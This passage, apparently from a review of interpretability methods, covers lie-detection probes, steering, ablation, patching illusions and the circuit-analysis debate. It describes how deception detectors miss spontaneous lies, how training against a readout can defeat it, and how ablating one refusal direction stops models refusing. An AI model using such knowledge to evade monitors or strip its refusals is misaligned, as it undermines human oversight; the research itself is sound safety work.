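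The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the $R^2$ of 0.98 less surprising. The probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so another probe whose scores correlate with it will also do well. The measure explains why ordinary angles between probes can mislead, but it requires a probe trained on the target domain, so it can't predict how a detector will perform on a kind of lie for which nobody has collected labelled examples.

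The geometry also changes with post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues tested probes for all of the five types of truth except ethics on sycophantic lies. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B to 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. Post-training seems to move the representation of sycophantic lying further from that of other falsehoods, so a probe developed on a base model may need to be validated again on the chat version.

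A general direction that detects truth well may still steer the model poorly. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong one. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and using factual questions favours directions from factual domains. The specific direction for sycophancy lowered the difference more than the general direction did. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, as $(1,1)$ was in the example above, and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers.

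### Layers and harder questions

The spectrum study took its main results from one layer and used statements of similar difficulty. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varied both the layer and the difficulty. The easiest task was to judge simple facts about cities. Harder tasks involved negation, two facts at once, or counting how many cities in a list belong to a country. Arithmetic statements required one to three operations.

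In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe for whether simple statements are true had almost perfect held-out accuracy from layer 4. But when Poulis and colleagues tested it on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, because the probe classified true statements as false and false ones as true. By the middle layers, it worked on both simple and negated statements. The early activations seem to represent whether the named city and country match, which gives the right answer only when the statement contains no "not". Testing the probe only on simple statements could not have revealed this.

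Truth directions for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists appeared later in the model and were less stable from layer to layer. Counting over two cities followed the earlier pattern of simple facts, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. They also found that asking the model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the direction and can improve transfer between factual tasks.

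These results limit the spectrum hypothesis more than they contradict it. Ying and colleagues found good transfer between types of truth at a layer chosen for that purpose, and Poulis and colleagues found that transfer depends on the layer and on how much processing the statement requires. Neither study shows that one direction tracks truth for every question a model can answer. A claim that a probe detects truth should therefore specify the model, tasks, prompts and layers on which the probe has passed testing.

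### A detector in deployment

Even a detector that passes these tests can produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and that a detector catches 90% of the deceptive ones and flags 1% of the honest ones. There are then 100 deceptive responses and 99,900 honest ones, so

$$\text{hits} = 0.9 \times 100 = 90, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 0.01 \times 99{,}900 = 999,$$

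$$\text{precision} = \frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8.3\%.$$

About eleven of every twelve alarms are false, so the detector would be a bad basis for automatically blocking responses. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. The detector is still useful for deciding what to review, since a person or a slower detector would have to examine only 1,089 responses to find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones.

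The assumed rates may also be optimistic. Researchers often set the 1% false-alarm rate on answers to ordinary instructions, but Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. If the rate on a particular service were 5%, precision would fall to 1.8%. If the detector caught only 2% of deceptive responses, the share of spontaneous lies flagged in the 70B model above, it would find two of the 100, so the absence of an alarm would be almost no evidence that a response was honest.

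Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors. One is to provide leads for an audit, where a detector can help even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically. The other is to support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the first use plausible but the second far beyond current methods. Training a model against a readout can make that readout less reliable, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

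## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A readout can be accurate on new data and in new domains even if no later component of the model uses the information it recovers from the residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites an example from Konrad and colleagues. A linear readout could recover the moral framing of a text from a model's activations, but the framing direction was almost at right angles to the one that decided the model's moral judgements, and it had no measurable effect on them. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

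### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues divide experiments on a direction into correlation, manipulation, termination and recovery. Correlation experiments measure how well the score predicts the concept, on familiar and unfamiliar data. A good result means that the activations contain information correlated with the concept, but it does not show whether later layers use that information.

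In manipulation experiments, researchers strengthen or weaken the activity along the direction and compare the model's behaviour with a baseline. If the behaviour differs, changing the activity by that amount at that layer has a causal effect. However, such a change may never occur when the model processes ordinary text.

Termination experiments remove the activity and measure how much performance drops, like lesion studies in neuroscience. A drop shows that the behaviour needed something in the removed activity. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) recount in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* that in 2024 Arditi and colleagues took the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, and that ablating this one direction stopped models from refusing. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because the model may also represent the feature elsewhere, or normally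 inactive backup components may take over, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.

Recovery experiments remove the concept completely and then restore only the activity along the direction. If the behaviour returns, that activity is sufficient for it, given everything else in the network. Removing the concept completely is difficult. Ying and colleagues found five directions at right angles to one another that all detected truth well, so removing one would leave the other four.

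A feature can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. For example, if a model refuses any request that looks violent or illegal, either feature is enough to cause a refusal, but neither is necessary. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend combining several kinds of evidence, although their own experiments mainly use correlation and manipulation.

### Steering and ablation

In symbols, steering an activation $h$ along a concept direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$ gives

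$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Ablation by projection instead removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\, v.$$

In the earlier sentiment example, the direction $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ has length 1 and gives the activation $(3, 1, 2)$ a score of 3.4. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ changes the activation to $(4.2, 1, 3.6)$ and raises the score to 5.4. Ablation instead subtracts $3.4v = (2.04, 0, 2.72)$ from the original activation, leaving $(0.96, 1, -0.72)$, which has a score of $0.576 - 0.576 = 0$. Steering adds 2 to every input's score and so preserves the differences between inputs, while ablation sets every score to 0, so the inputs no longer differ along $v$ in a way later layers could use.

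A score of zero isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose honest answers score about 5 and dishonest ones about 3. Ablation sets both to 0, far below even the dishonest scores, so the result may look like a strong push towards dishonesty. Setting every score to the average, 4, removes the same information with a smaller disturbance.

Steering with a fixed $v$ also pushes activations the same way for every input. Zou and colleagues got considerably stronger results with a contrast vector. They ran each input under two contrasting prompts and steered with the difference between the two activations. This requires extra computation for every input, and because the vector differs between inputs, the experiment can't show that the model uses one particular direction.

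### Controls for an intervention

Almost any large enough change to the activations will affect what a model writes, so researchers compare the concept direction with random directions of equal length. Galeone and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B's habit of wrapping JSON data in code fences (the marks that set code apart from text). They built a direction from the model's output weights by subtracting the row for a fence from the row for an opening brace. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every answer. None of 100 random directions did this, and neither did ten directions built from unrelated pairs of tokens, so the effect was not due to a general disturbance. But adding a direction made from the output weights for these two tokens is close to raising one token's logit directly, so we can learn little from the result about how the model represents more abstract concepts.

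In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models on factual questions, using the difference in mean activations between questions each model couldn't answer and questions it could. On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in a Llama model, 30 in a Qwen model and 18 in a Gemma model. A random direction with the same side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

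Steering also corrected some wrong answers, but the results give no reason to think that it improved the models' recall of facts. On questions that a model first got wrong but answered correctly in at least one of five further attempts, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, while the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Each group had only 33 to 71 questions.

Without random directions for comparison, the effect of a concept can look the same as the effect of a disturbance. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own steering and ablation tests, which lacked this control.

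A test also needs to cover a range of strengths. In the JSON experiment, every answer had fences at strengths below 2.5 and none did above 3.5, so a researcher who tried only a strength of 2 would have concluded that the direction did nothing. Very large strengths are also a problem because they push activations outside the range that normal text produces. The study of moral knowledge found its largest effects at a strength of 20, which is large enough to do this.

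Steering strengths are comparable only if they have a common unit. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) scales each direction so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it, and tests seven strengths from −2 to 2. The negative strengths show whether the direction can suppress the behaviour as well as produce it.

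Even at equal strength, one direction may disturb the model more than another. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at an equal side effect, which they measure on a set $N$ of neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. For example, if steering changes a prediction between two tokens from 50–50 to 60–40, the divergence is about 0.02.

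A small $K$ does not rule out damage elsewhere because it covers only neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Stickland and colleagues that steering modestly lowers performance on other tasks. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), adding a probe's direction only occasionally left unrelated concepts undisturbed. Researchers therefore also need to check fluency and performance on ordinary tasks. For the "unknown" direction, that includes how often the model stops answering questions it used to get right, which rose by 7, 3 and 1 points in the three models.

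A person or a language model also has to judge whether each open-ended answer shows the behaviour. A judge that knows which answers were steered may see the expected behaviour in ambiguous text. The judge should therefore receive a definition of the behaviour and a shuffled, unlabelled set of steered, unsteered and randomly steered answers. This works less well at high steering strengths, where repetitive or garbled text can reveal which answers were steered.

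The result of a steering test can also depend on what is measured. Bajwa and Poesio measured both how steering changed the model's own assessment of a text and how much of the behaviour a judge saw in the model's answers. The two measures sometimes gave contradictory results.

### The subspace patching illusion

An intervention can pass all these controls and still give a false picture of how the model works. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this for subspace patching, which copies only the part of an activation along one direction from one run to another. If $h_A$ is the activation in the source run, $h_B$ the activation in the run under study, and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

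$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v.$$

Suppose activations have two axes. The value on the first axis is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later component uses this value. The model's output is five times the value on the second axis, which is 0 for every input. The two possible activations are then $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the output is always 0.

Now patch from $(1, 0)$ into $(-1, 0)$ along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two scores are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so

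$$h_B' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The output jumps from 0 to 5 because the patch combines two unrelated things. The inputs differ along the first axis, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, while the second axis, which they call dormant, affects the output. The jump can therefore wrongly suggest that $v$ carries the concept and that the model uses it. Patching along either axis alone leaves the output at 0, as does copying the whole activation, which gives $(1, 0)$.

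Random directions are unlikely to expose the problem, since few directions in a large space would combine the right two axes. A method that searches for directions with large effects is much more likely to find one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in GPT-2 small that encodes which of two names came first. The model's task was to choose between the names to complete a sentence, as in "John gave a drink to". In the known circuit, the S-inhibition heads send information about the order of the names through the residual stream to the name movers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. The table shows how much of the model's preference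 for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name after the patch.

| What the patch copied | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction only | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons, but its output weights map their activations to 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the activation space's dimensions are disconnected from the rest of the model's computation. The direction DAS found in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, as expected under the illusion, while the direction in the residual stream lost little. Further experiments supported the view that the model normally uses the residual stream direction, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that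 patching is less prone to this illusion in the residual stream.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these cases as discoveries about how the network can behave. Their main argument uses a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat $(0, 0, 1)$ as the true direction and $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ as an illusory one. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along either direction gives an output of 5.

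Wu and colleagues test the true direction by removing its disconnected part, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5 and preserves only 20% of the original effect, so the test wrongly rejects the true direction.

However, the 20% depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, and if $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 again. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. Rescaling doesn't make the test more useful here, because the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. The toy network's output depends on only one direction in activation space, so any direction that affects the output points the same way once its disconnected part is removed.

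The broader argument in the reply is stronger. The inputs determine which directions activations vary in, and there is no reason for these to exclude directions that the next weights ignore. A faithful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part too. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the axes of the toy network swaps the roles of the true and the illusory direction. They add that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix the activations of separate components.

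Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The MLP direction removed 46.7% of the preference for the correct name but changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues would count that as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, and that three effects of this size would together change the prediction. Their second experiment, on factual recall, is easier to criticize. It trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not do anything more general than produce that one answer.

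Copying the MLP's whole activation in GPT-2 moves the answer slightly the wrong way, so the 46.7% can't be the layer's normal contribution. This supports Makelov and colleagues, whatever one calls the effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into parts at right angles, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. In the two-axis example, the other part lies along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching it gives $(0, -1)$ and an output of −5, which cancels the 5. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

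The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so DAS tends to select such parts. In one example, Tanyel and Ayvaz had Qwen2.5-0.5B judge a film review. Swapping the whole review for one with the opposite sentiment changed the answer by an amount they call $T$. Copying the whole activation at the word "cherished" in layer 10 changed it by $0.10T$, but copying one learned direction there changed it by $0.86T$. Training DAS to match the network's own effect, instead of maximising the effect, removed most of the excess, both just before the output and at sites inside the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the whole-activation effect next to the learned one. If copying the whole activation does nothing, an effect from a learned part is not evidence that the network uses that location.

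This check measures the size of an effect, so it doesn't catch every illusion. In the toy network from the original paper, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole activation without being an illusion, as the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 did. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to prevent illusions by choosing subspaces that are nearly independent of one another, regardless of their effect, and patching them only in the residual stream.

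A difference in means isn't trained to change the output, so it is less likely to find a dormant axis. In the two-axis example, the difference in means is $(2, 0)$. Projecting onto it identifies the concept perfectly, but adding it doesn't change the output. Adding $(0, 1)$ would steer the output very well, even though the second axis never changes on real inputs. Successful steering therefore shows that the model can respond to a direction, but not that it normally does.

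### How reliable steering is

A direction can steer well on average and still push the model the wrong way on many individual inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) called this anti-steerability and found it in almost half the inputs of many datasets. For many behaviours, the typical effect was too small to count as steering. These failures arose partly because the vectors interacted with the models' preferences for certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the training data used each option equally often.

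Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, they computed a difference in means from 250 examples and added it in layer 13. They measured the change in the logit gap between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't. The gap grew on average, but it shrank for about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

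Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven worked about equally well, even though the vectors they produced from the same examples had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Success depended much more on the behaviour being steered. Steering worked better when the differences between pairs of activations pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples separated cleanly along the vector. Researchers can check both properties before they steer. Braun and colleagues suggest that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour as one coherent direction. They tested only one older model, using only multiple-choice questions.

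The 2024 study tested a Llama and a Qwen model and found that the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes this as a sign that steerability is largely a property of the dataset. It also notes that steering carries over best to new prompts when the model already tends to show the behaviour.

Some failures affect a whole task. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the difference in means steered the wrong way at most layers on three of four tasks. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured effects relative to random vectors of the same length. The standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer encoding, about zero with the encoding reversed, and 5.49 with direct answers. A vector that only made the behaviour more likely would have worked under every encoding, so the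 original test must also have measured something about the answer format.

The effect can also depend on the model's confidence. Sadeghi and Becker's direction for "unknown" worked on inconsistent errors, but it raised the share of "I don't know" answers by only 2 to 5 percentage points on errors the model repeated in at least four of five further attempts. A random direction also affected inconsistent errors more than repeated ones, which suggests that adding almost any direction can change an uncertain answer. Anyone who wants to use steering as a safeguard should therefore test it on confident errors, where it is likely to have the least effect.

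### When the best detector is not the best steering vector

As the utility experiments showed, the best detector of a concept can be a poor steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker tested how general this is with a continuous range of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each class and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ is simply the difference in means. As $\lambda$ gets smaller, the direction increasingly corrects for unrelated variation, as Fisher's linear discriminant does.

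For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, the best probes had a fairly small $\lambda$ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The best steering directions were always closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means when their side effects were equal. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. But the sentiment vectors came from complete reviews, while the steering test used different texts. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the advantage of the in-between direction shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models. The gap between the best probe and the best steering direction remained, and it appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and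 concept.

The pattern doesn't hold for every behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression with the difference in means on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better for detection and the difference in means was better for steering. The results were reversed for sycophancy, and they attribute this reversal partly to the data. They also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. In the experiments on the truthfulness spectrum, the general truth direction slightly lowered the preference for correct answers.

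Galeone and colleagues studied a sharper failure in Gemma 2 2B. The model often answers questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 on, a linear probe and the difference in means both separated real from invented names perfectly, but adding the difference in means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. An SAE entry responded to unknown names, but amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't change how often the model refused. Ablating the 500 neurons that best separated real from invented names had no effect either.

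A direction that raised the logits of typical refusal words worked better, but it was a weak detector. Its cosine similarity with a detecting direction built the same way, from cautious opening words, was only 0.12. Turning the detecting direction 15 degrees towards refusal raised the refusal rate to 73% for obviously invented names and 60% for plausible ones, while the model refused 1.8% of questions about real things. Perfect detection came with almost no control, which is more informative than the unsurprising result that promoting refusal words produces refusals. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the two directions did not predict how steerable a behaviour is, though they had first hoped it would. The angle was about as large for behaviours they could steer as for those they couldn't.

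Steering can fail because of the vector, so a failure with one detecting direction doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept.

### Results and the conclusions they permit

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The score predicts the concept on new data | The activations contain information that goes with the concept | Whether the model uses it |
| Steering changes the behaviour more than random directions with equal side effects | The model can respond to this direction | Whether it does so on ordinary inputs |
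| Ablation weakens the behaviour more than ablating random directions | The behaviour depends on something along the direction | Whether that something is the concept |
| Ablation has no effect | The behaviour can do without this direction | Whether another component has taken over |
| Restoring only this direction brings the behaviour back | The direction is sufficient, given the rest of the network | Whether other directions would also be sufficient |
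| A learned direction has an effect, but copying the whole activation has none | A researcher can change the output from this location | Whether the model ever uses this route |

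## The case for adding circuit analysis, and the case against

A direction that has passed the tests so far detects a concept in varied data, and changing the activations along it changes the model's behaviour. The tests do not show which components write to the direction or what later components compute from it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three questions, which researchers took up in this order: whether the activations encode a property, whether a component causes a behaviour, and what algorithm leads from the input to the behaviour. Probes address the first question and interventions the second. The third requires circuit analysis, and researchers disagree about whether answering it is possible or worth the effort.

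### Two views from neuroscience

Zou and colleagues frame the disagreement using two views of the brain from a 2021 paper by Barack and Krakauer. On the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from circuits formed by connections between particular neurons. On the Hopfieldian view, it results from representational spaces, which the brain implements as patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They call mechanistic interpretability bottom-up and associate it with the Sherringtonian view, while representation engineering, which they call top-down, follows the Hopfieldian view.

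Suppose a model plays the student who threw out the gradebook and falsely tells the teacher that the grade was a B. A Sherringtonian explanation would identify the heads that retrieve the real grade and the components that keep it out of the output. A Hopfieldian explanation would describe how the activations move, token by token, into a region associated with dishonesty. According to Zou and colleagues, Sherringtonian explanations have worked for simple mechanisms but had limited success with complex ones.

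The labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" are still in use, but they don't divide the methods cleanly. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) lists sparse autoencoders as bottom-up, although their entries, like RepE's, are directions across many neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes top-down methods within mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers start by listing algorithms the model might be using. The disagreement is easier to follow as one about whether an explanation of a concept has to include the components that produce and use it.

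### The case for stopping at the direction

Zou and colleagues argue that complex systems have emergent properties, which are not found in their parts. One could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a program from its assembly code, but this is rarely useful. In the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Andy Zou gives the ideal gas law as an example. A gas consists of a huge number of particles moving chaotically, yet a short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature, and people can use it without tracking individual particles. Zou hopes to find similar general rules for neural networks.

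Knowledge of the molecules also explains why the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure, where their size and the attraction between them start to matter. Research on concept directions hasn't yet produced a rule that holds over as wide a range of conditions as the gas law, or a theory of where its rules should fail.

Zou also makes a more practical argument in the talk, that studies of small models have had little effect on how people monitor and control the systems they use, while top-down methods have already had an effect. Zou's example is circuit breaking, which trains a model so that activations leading to harmful output get disrupted. Despite its name, the method involves no circuit analysis. In a public competition to jailbreak about 25 models, most were jailbroken within about an hour, but some of those trained with circuit breaking had not been jailbroken after a month. Zou's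 company built these models and ran the competition, and participants could only send prompts. Zou expected that someone with access to the weights could still jailbreak them. Even so, the result is reasonable evidence that researchers can make a model safer without tracing a circuit.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the strongest criticism of circuit research in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published by AI Frontiers on 15 May. They recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will fail. Hendrycks also co-wrote the original RepE paper, so he is judging the two approaches as a contributor to one of them.

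One of its arguments is that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model itself could presumably be far smaller. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a related position, that faithful explanations become more complex along with the system until they are useless.

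This is a good argument against expecting a readable account of a whole model, but a weaker one against tracing a single behaviour. It also applies to concept directions at least as much as to circuits, because a direction reduces a whole activation to a single score. The probes that detected instructed lies but not spontaneous ones missed the kind of unusual case that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about.

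The essay also compares models with people, who often can't explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next. But people can't inspect their own neurons. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers studying a network know every parameter, can read every activation, and can intervene as often as they like. They still have to work out what those numbers mean. Population-level methods may have succeeded in neuroscience partly because brains are hard to measure, a limit that doesn't apply to artificial networks.

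### The track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience. They describe the returns from interpretability so far as "roughly nonexistent" and give five examples:

- Feature visualisations, which are images designed to activate a neuron strongly, are often too abstract to interpret.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a model. In a 2020 study, they barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.
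- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but a different dataset gave a different pattern.
- Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. A slight change in the task's format made these components perform worse.
- Sparse autoencoders were less accurate than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

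Only the Chinchilla study is circuit analysis. Saliency maps are about inputs, and Zou and colleagues themselves treat both saliency maps and feature visualisation as separate from mechanistic interpretability. In the BERT neuron and SAE cases, researchers interpreted activations, and the interpretations turned out to be wrong or not very useful. RepE also interprets activations. Some of its probes scored below chance on new domains, and some of its steering vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on a third of test questions.

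The newsletter edition of the essay also overstates a change at Google DeepMind, reporting that it had made mechanistic interpretability as a whole a lower priority. The DeepMind team announced this only for sparse autoencoders, as the version on the AI Frontiers website states.

The Chinchilla example shows that tracing a circuit in a large model can be slow, and that a circuit can depend on the prompts used to find it, just as a probe depends on its training data. Both findings count against circuit analysis, but they come from a single study from 2023.

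### What happens when researchers remove layers

Both the essay and the RepE paper also rely heavily on the observation that models often keep working when researchers remove an entire layer. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the organisation between components matters more than the components in isolation. That conclusion is hard to use against circuits, because a circuit describes how components are organised. Zou and colleagues make the stronger claim that the observation is incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition. They cite a 2016 study of image networks by Veit and colleagues, and the work on language models by McGrath and colleagues.

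Some robustness follows from the architecture, because the final vector in a transformer is a sum. Removing a layer deletes some terms and leaves the rest in place, although later layers then receive a different input. McGrath and colleagues found that the architecture does not explain all of the robustness. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, and measured how much every later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's original answer.

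In one case, McGrath and colleagues disabled the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 began to contribute much more. They call this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs also normally lower the leading answer's logit, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was disabled. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. So if a layer contributes 2.0 to the logit, disabling it lowers the logit by only about 0.6. Someone who judged the layer by this drop would greatly underestimate its role in the intact model.

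*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies a third source of robustness, the rescaling that a transformer applies to its final vector. Removing a component can shorten this vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the output. The paper demonstrates this with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling could have compensated for the removal.

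Researchers found all three mechanisms by following individual components. McGrath and colleagues also connect their result to the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already reported backup heads. A circuit can include backups, so the robustness is compatible with circuits. But it rules out a simpler picture, in which each behaviour depends on a single chain of components and the damage from removing one measures its importance. McGrath and colleagues warn that this complicates automatic searches for circuits.

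Later experiments also show that robustness to layer removal depends on the task. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers the original models had written. A Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out a solution. They then retrained all the weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below the original 79.3%.

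Removing a single layer sometimes badly damaged a particular skill. Shrestha and colleagues gave Llama 200 arithmetic problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and checked only the first token of the answer, so the model didn't have to write any reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed certain layers near the middle. Without layer 23, a Qwen model made many more bracket-matching mistakes when writing code. But for most layers, removing that layer alone left summaries of news articles about as good.

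Two other papers found the same contrast. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), removing the most important layers lowered performance on mathematics by 60–80%, while the largest drops on factual questions were 10–30%. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also reports sharp drops on GSM8K when middle or deep layers are removed.

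These results weaken the general claim that models keep their behaviour when entire layers are removed. They don't prove that arithmetic has a neat circuit, since a layer contains many components with different roles. It is an open question whether removing layers affects deception more as it affects arithmetic or as it affects fact recall. A lie that requires the model to track what its listener knows could well depend on specific layers.

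### Features of the activations and features of the model

The main argument for adding circuit analysis is that activations alone may give a researcher the wrong concepts. Features of the activations compactly describe the patterns in one layer's activations. They can differ from features of the model, which are the variables that the model uses in its computation. Methods such as PCA and sparse autoencoders look for features of the activations, because they use only the activations and not what the next layer does with them.

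One reason for a mismatch is that activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes each number separately and never uses the relationship. An analyst who studies the activations will find the curve, or a distorted version of it, and may think the network learned it. The random transformers that Heap and colleagues studied are an extreme case, because their activations produced well-labelled SAE entries even though the networks had learned nothing.

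A mismatch is also possible when the model does use the information in question, as an example with coloured shapes shows. A model represents colour on one axis (1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape on another (1 for square, −1 for circle). A red square then has the activation $(1, 1)$ and a blue circle $(-1, -1)$. Suppose that later components read colour and shape separately, so these two are the features of the model. An SAE with four entries could learn either of two dictionaries:

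| Dictionary | Entries | Entries active per object | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | red $(1,0)$, blue $(-1,0)$, square $(0,1)$, circle $(0,-1)$ | 2 | $2\lambda$ |
| Combined | red square $(1,1)$, red circle $(1,-1)$, blue square $(-1,1)$, blue circle $(-1,-1)$ | 1 | $\lambda$ |

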